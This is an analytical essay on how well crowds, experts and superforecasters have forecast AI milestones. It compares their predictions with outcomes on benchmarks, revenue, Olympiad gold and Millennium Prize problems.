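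*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates the effect with Metaculus data from August 2024. Only 35 of the 2,018 resolved events had a deadline still in the future, but including them made events look about 1.5 percentage points more frequent for a given forecast. Leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its answer is already known, removes the bias. According to Lehmann, Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

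The distortion can be much larger for AI milestones because many of those questions stay open for decades. An analysis from July 2021 covered 41 Metaculus questions that asked for the date of an AI development. Seven had resolved, six of them early, which makes the crowd look too cautious. But the crowd had also given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of having resolved by then, and only two had, so on those five it expected developments too soon.

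More worryingly, the same analysis found that the true answer fell inside the middle half of the forecast on only two of 16 numerical questions, when it should have done so on about eight. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 tries. They weren't fully independent, and 16 is a small number. But if the AGI forecasts are too narrow in the same way, the milestone has a better than even chance of arriving outside the quartiles Metaculus shows.

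### The tournament commissioned in 2019

The 2021 analysis found weak signs that forecasters expected more AI progress than occurred. The next large batch of results came from a prize-money tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023, using the weighted Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed to new forecasts.

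The 69 forecasts showed no overall lean toward fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. They overestimated computing power and the number of research papers published on various topics. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

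Prieto raises the possibility that AI exceeds people's expectations on tests and falls short of them in the world, but gives reasons for caution. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Paper counts over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. In the comments, Prieto adds that the worst misses on computing came from spikes in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by the pandemic and cryptocurrency miners. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

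The distribution of the errors is harder to explain away. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th percentile and its median. If the forecasts were calibrated, the true value would fall between those two points four times as often as below the 10th percentile. The forecasters were badly overconfident when they were too optimistic, much like those in the 2021 analysis.

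### The log score

For accuracy, Prieto used a log score. On a yes-or-no question, this is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. On a numerical question it is

score = log₂(*f*(*x*) / *u*)

where *x* is the true value, *f*(*x*) is the density of the forecast at that value (how thickly it piled up probability there), and *u* is the density of a forecast spread evenly over the question's range. An even spread scores 0. Each additional point means that the forecast was twice as dense at the truth.

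Someone who spreads their whole forecast evenly over a quarter of the range scores 2 if the answer falls inside that quarter and would score minus infinity if it fell outside. To prevent infinite penalties, Metaculus adds a thin, even layer of probability to every numerical forecast. An overconfident forecast that misses still scores very badly under this rule, whereas a Brier score can never be worse than 1.

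The tournament forecasts scored 0.701 on average, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. They typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the probability density that an even spread would have given it, while Metaculus forecasts in general gave it about 4.5 times. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance and done worse than usual despite the prizes.

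Mühlbacher objected to the comparison with 2.17 because it used scores taken when questions closed. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, while most Metaculus questions close much nearer to the event. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. Averaging each score over the question's whole life would be fairer, but Mühlbacher expected a qualitatively similar result, so the objection probably explains only part of the gap.

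His other objection, to the 70% figure, is stronger. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will outscore a forecast that gives every total the same probability only two times in three, because unlikely totals such as 2 and 12 sometimes come up. A 70% success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how good the forecasts were.

A mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions in an earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020. Choosing the forecasters may have helped, or those questions may have been easier. Somewhat reassuringly, accuracy in the tournament was no lower on questions that resolved about two years after closing than on those that resolved within a year.

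After this exchange, Metaculus opened a question on whether its community would keep underestimating benchmark results. Prieto was about 80% confident that the community had underestimated them until then, but thought forecasters had probably learned from it.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a forecasting survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose staff wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which was open from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, and asked people to predict where various measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025. The organizers advertised it on Twitter, on their mailing list and through people they knew. They kept 421 respondents after filtering the data.

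People answered only once, as in an expert survey, but they had volunteered and the organizers scored them, as on Metaculus.

The respondents weren't a cross-section of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped write up the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, while the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 5%.

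Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey, by Binksmith and colleagues, gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, seventeen years earlier than the 2047 from AI Impacts. The definitions differ, though, because the AI Digest question covered "every cognitive task", which leaves out physical work.

Metaculus hosted the same questions, and its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gives its forecasts as of February 2025, with only 8 to 15 people forecasting on each question. The table compares them with the AI Digest results. The survey figure is the median of the respondents' own median estimates.

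| Measure | Level given at the start | Survey median | Metaculus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |
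| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $16.3 billion | $30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts of large changes. A forecast that 2025 would look like 2024 would have been badly wrong on every row. Two of the survey's five benchmark forecasts were too low, one was too high and two were almost exact, so the survey shows no sign of the earlier tendency to underestimate benchmarks across the board. Its 421 volunteers did about as well as the dozen Metaculus users, coming closer on three of the six measures and further off on the other three.

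### How good were the near misses?

The FrontierMath forecast looks the most accurate, but this is partly an accident. On December 20, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model it said had scored about 25% on the test, when the previous record was 2%. Epoch AI reports that forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low and those made afterward were about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% fell between the two groups' forecasts.

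Smaller caveats apply to other rows. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and two newer models that might have scored higher were never tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its outcome comes from a somewhat different test. On Cybench, the organizers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents also seem to have thought that labs would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

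Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. OpenAI's part of the $4.7 billion baseline dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from that higher baseline, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas actual growth was about 4.8-fold.

This group expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet its forecast for revenue, the measure closest to economic impact, was too low by nearly half. The economic forecasts in Prieto's tournament had been slightly too high, so adjusting community forecasts by a fixed amount for past bias would have made the revenue forecast worse.

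Respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Some respondents added ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. The average over the seven numerical questions was about 77%, close to the ideal 80% and much better than the narrow forecasts in the 2021 analysis. However, the hundreds of ranges were scored against only seven outcomes, so they amount to seven tests.

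The score on the yes-or-no questions depends heavily on how one of them is resolved. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' danger in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised the first two ratings. In April 2025 it rewrote its rating system, and Binksmith and colleagues announced that they wouldn't be able to resolve the last question, but Epoch AI lists it as a yes. If it is counted as a yes, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26 on the three questions, slightly worse than answering 50% to each, and if it is left out, the score is 0.14.

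### Accurate for a year, divided over decades

The respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median for HLMI was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says these results would "naively" suggest that AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030.

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and people who expected it later showed no clear difference in accuracy on the benchmark questions. Epoch AI found that the early group had an average score of −0.014 and the late group +0.059, where higher is better. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear by chance 39% of the time. Accuracy on these questions is therefore not a reason to prefer one group's HLMI date over the other's.

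People can agree about next year and disagree by decades about HLMI because the date depends on both how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. A one-year benchmark forecast tests only the first. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward human-level AI, rather than how fast they expect scores to rise. RE-Bench, for instance, uses tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. A model with the top score could therefore still be anywhere from two to twenty years away from replacing a researcher.

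Speed is somewhat related to the dispute. The early group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, on FrontierMath for example, but over a single year the difference was too small to show which group was right.

Small errors about speed can also compound. A forecaster who started from the correct revenue figure and expected it to triple in a year would have been too low by a factor of 1.6. Repeating that mistake every year would make the forecast too low by a factor of about ten after five years. A forecaster whose error hardly matters at the end of 2025 could therefore be off by many years on the date of HLMI.

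Still, the respondents mostly passed a test they could have failed. Their benchmark forecasts were not far too high, and their revenue forecast was half the real figure, so they were not overestimating everything out of excitement, as people with early AGI dates are often suspected of doing. The results don't support 2030, but they remove one reason for dismissing it. The AI Futures Project's own staff also did well. Three who made their names public came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, although staff who had done badly were free to stay anonymous.

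Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, and the 2025 results suggest that these milestones should be chosen carefully. The most useful questions would look three or five years ahead and draw clearly different answers from people who expect HLMI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2050. One example is whether AI can run a research project for a month without help. The second AI Digest survey, which closed in January 2026, again covers a single year. The first survey also did not separate AI experts from practiced forecasters. Doing so would require asking both groups the same questions, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did in 2022.

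## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. Its main subject was the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats would cause a global catastrophe by 2100. The organizers also asked dozens of shorter-range questions, including several about AI milestones, and some of those now have answers.

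The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, but summaries disagree about which group had 80 members and which had 89. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

The superforecasters had earned that title on short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The experts had published on or worked on one of the threats, so only some of them specialized in AI. When the institute reports what "domain experts" forecast about AI, it means only the AI specialists.

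### Four stages and three kinds of reward

Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, describes the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams for another round of debate. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update again.

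All participants answered the questions about catastrophe, plus a random selection of the 45 shorter-range questions. They wrote their reasons at each stage. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, whereas the AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes.

The organizers paid cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could also earn money for accuracy on questions that would resolve fairly soon, and for correctly guessing what other participants would forecast. This last method, called reciprocal scoring, is for questions about 2050 or 2100, which will resolve too late to pay anyone. The idea is that the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude is to think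 carefully about the question yourself. But a forecaster who spots a mistake everyone else is making earns nothing for it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. The two groups' forecasts stayed far enough apart to score separately, which makes the groups easier to compare.

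### What they expected of AI

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament in September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. That count is higher than the number of topics, presumably because many questions asked about several years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
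|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY: reading comprehension on long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average of these and gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every item. *Language models surprised us* concludes that machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people failed to anticipate the progress of 2022 and 2023.

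How bad these numbers are depends on how independent the four results are. The percentages are presumably the probabilities each group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. For a well-calibrated forecaster, such percentages would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions, with an average of 50%. If the four results were independent, that forecaster would average 24.6% or lower, as the experts did, about once in 25 tries, and 9.7% or lower, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000. On that assumption, the superforecasters clearly misjudged AI, and the experts probably did too.

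But the four results are closely related. All of them depended largely on how quickly large language models improved, and a better model tends to do better on mathematics problems, exams and reading comprehension alike. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the four results would count as only one piece of evidence. A well-calibrated forecaster would then do as badly as the experts one time in four and as badly as the superforecasters one time in ten, so neither group's performance would be unusual. The actual correlation is somewhere between zero and perfect.

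For the same reason, the experts' lead over the superforecasters is weak evidence. Anyone who expected somewhat more from language models than the superforecasters did, whether from deep knowledge or general enthusiasm, would have been more accurate on all four.

The spending forecasts fit the pattern too, but they concern the same boom. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was about $65 million. Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, so the superforecasters' figure was already too low in 2023. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he thought both figures would be too low.

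In the same interview, a year before the scoring, Karger guessed that the experts might do better on AI, where things were moving faster. His guess makes it less likely that the institute just noticed a chance pattern after the scoring, though he had already seen how a couple of the questions were turning out.

### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between a median forecaster and one slightly above the median, and it wasn't statistically significant.

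This is compatible with the experts' lead on AI, because the four AI results make up only about a tenth of the questions. The rest covered other measures of AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, and sensible forecasters get almost the same score on those questions. If an expert gave such an event 3% and a superforecaster 1%, their Brier scores would be 0.0009 and 0.0001.

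The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tons a year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tons and the experts 600,000, or 60 times the real amount.

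In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. If specialists are generally optimistic about their own subject, the AI experts may have been less wrong only because AI happened to advance quickly. Two fields are too few to establish this, but they are a good reason not to conclude from the AI results that experts forecast technology better than superforecasters do.

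### Trend lines and medians

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms that require no knowledge of the subject. One predicts no change, and the other extends the recent trend. For example, if a price fell from $10 to $9 to $8 over three years, the second algorithm predicts $7 for the next.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which predicting no change is usually right. The participants also forecast much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

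A trend line is a good minimum standard for forecasts of benchmark scores, research spending and other quantities with a history of measurements. It helps much less with AGI, because there is no agreed measure of AGI to extrapolate.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 84th. The median does better because individual errors cancel. If one person's forecast for the price of hydrogen is too high and another's is too low, the median can still be close. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend line.

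The gain doesn't show that combining experts and superforecasters works better than using either group alone, because it compares the median with individual forecasters, not with either group's own median. A median also can't remove a mistake that most people share. On MMLU, the experts gave the actual result a 25% chance and the superforecasters gave it 7.2%, so a pooled forecast would most likely have fallen between the two and been worse than the experts' own.

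### Who took part

The tournament's experts had different backgrounds from the AI Impacts respondents, who had all published at leading AI venues. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. This is his impression from the small part of the tournament he saw.

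Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement expect powerful AI soon, so the experts' higher probabilities for AI progress may partly reflect their social circles as well as their knowledge. The commenters also quote dropout rates of about 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, and those who stayed for dozens of hours of debate may not be typical.

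The superforecasters weren't a random sample either. Three whom Karger tried to recruit declined because they didn't believe the threats were serious. McCluskey had the impression that many of those who joined saw recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

More fundamentally, superforecasters are a screened group, while Metaculus is open to anyone, so the superforecasters' poor result on AI doesn't mean a Metaculus date will be just as inaccurate.

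A separate experiment suggests that the difference matters. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind. After a year the actual results were far above what the forecasters had thought likely, and Steinhardt began to publish his own forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* compares the Hypermind forecasters, Metaculus and others on results up to June 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, and the superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most.

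That is only a small point in favor of the open crowd. Two of the benchmarks are the same as in the tournament, so the two comparisons partly measure the same surprise. Steinhardt also had the advantage of starting after a year in which everyone had visibly guessed too low.

### Their dates for advanced AI

Both groups also forecast when "advanced AI" would arrive. The definition was close to Metaculus's criteria for "general" AI, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. The AI experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The gap was similar for when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, with medians of 2038 for the experts and 2050 for the superforecasters.

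These dates allow an unusually fair comparison with Metaculus because the criteria are so similar. On October 31, 2022, the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for "weakly general" AI and 2040 for "general" AI. Hadshar ranks the tournament's definition between the two in difficulty, so a Metaculus date for it would probably have fallen between 2028 and 2040, at least six years before the AI experts' date and at least twenty before the superforecasters'.

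Neither the definition nor the date of asking can explain why the crowd forecast an earlier date than the experts here. That leaves differences in who the forecasters were or how they worked. Some of the tournament's teams had noticed the disagreement and attributed it to an optimistic bias in Metaculus's AI forecasts. The superforecasters' tendency to forecast later dates may also have been temporary, since their forecasts in the institute's 2026 panel were slightly earlier than the experts', under a different definition.

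Another question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

The superforecasters' answers imply about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070, if the probability rises in a straight line from 2050 to 2100. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI differently, as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely or to transform society as deeply, and more people answered it. Still, the drop is very large given that both questions were about "AGI".

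The same survey also got inconsistent answers to two questions that defined the event the same way. One asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined only as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The other asked for the chance of such growth by 2100, without mentioning AI. The second probability can't be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Yet the superforecasters' median was 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, and the AI experts' median was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100.

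Superforecasters are supposed to be good at this kind of consistency, and they had just spent months on such questions. Their answers were much more consistent than the AI experts' answers, but the wording still affected them. Careless answers from researchers paid $50 therefore do not fully explain the framing effects in the AI Impacts survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute highlights a question that is still open, whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did, although the 9% comes from only five people. A "no" is more likely but would barely separate the groups, because the superforecasters gave it 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of just 1.09. Their forecasts for 2050 differ much more, but nobody can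 score a "no" on those for another 24 years.

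## Mathematics milestones: Olympiad gold and a Millennium Prize problem

AI has reached two mathematics milestones whose dates both experts and crowds had tried to predict. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best high-school students. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

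Most forecasters thought neither milestone was likely so soon. But the questions they answered had different requirements, and some stayed open after most people would have said AI had reached the milestone.

### Gold, but not open-source

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute counts the July 2025 results as gold, so the forecasts can be scored. Their Brier scores are about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

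Metaculus had its own question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021). According to the criteria quoted in a comment on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, an AI had to do well enough on the most recent Olympiad test to earn the equivalent of a gold medal. The July 2025 results met that requirement, but the AI also had to be open-source, and OpenAI, which announced its gold on July 19, had used a private model.

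The question therefore stayed open, as did a smaller one, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024), which only 21 people had answered by March 2025.

| When | Median for an open-source AI | Median for a publicly available language model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | July 2026 | – |
| March 2025 | – | December 2025 |
| Just before the July 2025 Olympiad | June 21, 2026 | January 10, 2026 |
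| August 2025 | August 15, 2026 | – |
| October 2025 | August 15, 2026 | July 7, 2026 |
| November 2025 | August 28, 2026 | – |

Four months after AI reached Olympiad gold, anyone who took the last date as the crowd's forecast for that milestone would have thought it was still nine months away. The person who made the $500 bet avoided this problem by copying all the Metaculus conditions except the open-source one. The July 2025 results appear to meet the bet's terms.

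The November forecast also included some outdated opinions. Its lower quartile was July 15, 2025, so the community still put a quarter of its probability on dates before OpenAI's announcement, although no AI had publicly won gold before then. Only one person had joined the question since August, and many of the others had probably not returned to it.

Disagreements over wording also affected forecasts about the programming Olympiad. On February 3, 2025, Metaculus resolved its question about whether AI would win gold in that contest. Two months later, Manifold traders still gave only an 83% chance that AI would do so before 2026.

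### What updating was worth

In October 2024, the Metaculus forecast for an open-source AI winning Olympiad gold had a lower quartile of March 2025 and a median of July 2026. Interpolating linearly between those dates gives about a 31% chance by July 2025. This is far above the tournament's 2.3% and 8.6%, even though Metaculus users were forecasting a harder event.

The crowd could take in two years of AI progress, while the tournament's forecasts stayed fixed after October 2022. The comparison therefore measures the value of updating and is weak evidence of who forecasts better. The superforecasters might also have said 30% if asked again in October 2024.

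Updating didn't always make the crowd's forecasts more accurate. In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* and related markets gave AI a 68% chance of gold at that summer's Olympiad. By June, weeks before the contest, they had lowered it to 45%. The passage of time can't explain the drop, because the contest had a fixed date and hadn't yet taken place. The Brier score worsened from 0.10, which is good, to 0.30, which is slightly worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. On Metaculus, the forecast date for a publicly available model also moved about a month later that spring, to January 2026.

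Markets with few traders also add noise. In June, one small Manifold market put 77% on 2025 as the first year of an AI gold and 8% on 2024, for a total of 85% by the end of 2025. A separate market on gold at any Olympiad by the end of 2025 stood at 58%.

### Two Millennium problems in one autumn

The first Millennium Prize problem that AI solved was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the last, accepted it.

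OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems a week earlier, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at the company directed 10,000 AI agents. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related work, with heavy use of AI.

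On November 20, Alpöge announced on his website a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In his statement, quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), he wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks that also found no errors.

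### Four forecasts of slightly different events

The table shows what forecasters expected before these proofs. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

| Who and when | Forecast | Event | Formal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | AI could solve a famous open mathematics problem | The survey has no judge |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | Deadlines still ahead |
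| Metaculus, June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 | AI solves one "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Open in June 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 10% by the end of 2026 | Another Millennium problem falls | Deadline December 31, 2026 |

The AI Impacts survey's definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year to prepare. OpenAI did the task in September 2026, so it was arguably feasible by September 2025, only nine months after researchers gave it a median date of 2054.

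A median date isn't directly comparable to a probability, even though the 29-year gap sounds worse than any of the probabilities in the table. Suppose a researcher expected a solution around 2054 and thought that, in each year until then, the problem had the same chance of being solved if it was still open. That researcher would have given about a 4% chance to a solution by September 2026, which is lower than the panel's 10% by 2027, but not drastically.

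The panel's wording was the broadest. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered, and that superforecasters and members of the public gave similar probabilities. The experts' median was 20%, but they disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The top quarter therefore gave the actual outcome at least five times the probability that the bottom quarter did.

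The median forecasts were close to what the history of the prizes would predict. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. If solutions kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's figures for AI were 10%, 20% and 60%. The median expert's forecasts up to 2030 therefore implied that AI would speed up mathematics very little. Many people with low forecasts cited this history, while those with high forecasts mostly ignored it or argued that AI had changed the situation.

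Some panelists seem to have forecast when a prize would be awarded, although the question asked only about solving a problem. Clay's rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding a prize, and many panelists with low forecasts argued that this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. On that reading, the answer for 2027 would be no even now, because a prize for Navier–Stokes couldn't come before September 2028. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) also reports that OpenAI won't claim the money. The panel's median of 10% probably mixes forecasts of a solution with forecasts of a prize.

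Panelists also disagreed about how much help counts as substantial. One noted that the criteria require a contribution "likely not producible without AI". That could matter for the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the draft is correct, someone could argue that proving the hypothesis didn't require AI. The Navier–Stokes proof would still meet the panel's description, since OpenAI's agents found it themselves.

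The Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is much stricter. Judging by Alpöge's description of working with Claude, the Riemann proof probably doesn't meet the requirement of "operating independently". The Navier–Stokes proof is more likely to, though a judge would have to decide whether agents directed by mathematicians were independent. A journal must also publish the proof, and refereeing a major proof often takes a year or more. The Lean check doesn't satisfy this requirement, although it guards against errors better than most referees do.

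This delay means that the Metaculus median of December 2035 was partly a forecast of how long academic publishing would take. It also came from only 17 people. The question's scale starts on January 1, 2030, so forecasters had to put a proof in 2026 and a proof in 2029 in the same "before 2030" category. Even so, the forecasters had known for about a month that an OpenAI model had resolved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and they still gave little more than a one-in-four chance that the milestone would be reached in the next three and a half years.

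### When a low forecast is a mistake

AI solving a problem doesn't prove the panel's 10% estimate wrong, but it can disprove a flat prediction. One panelist quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI's proof, that "we're very far away" from AI making a serious contribution to these problems.

Other panelists relied on a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians would solve one of the problems within "a year or year and a half". The predicted date was off by only about two months, though another company solved one first.

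People with much better information were surprised too. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said of the model's attempt on the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any". Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. If even they didn't expect the proofs, a low forecast from the panel may have been reasonable given what its members could know. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster said that the Millennium question hadn't felt harder than others, but that only people's accuracy would show whether it was.

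Several surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse than one. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, then about a 10% chance that it would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and then, evidently after the Navier–Stokes proof, a 10% chance that it would solve another before the end of 2026. All three happened.

A common cause could mean that the tournament's AI results amount to little more than one surprise. This defense of the forecasters is weaker here, because each forecast came after the previous surprise. A well-calibrated forecaster who had underestimated AI at the Olympiad would have adjusted for that when forecasting the Millennium problems, and again after Navier–Stokes. For such a forecaster, the three probabilities can be multiplied, giving a joint probability of about 1 in 4,300.

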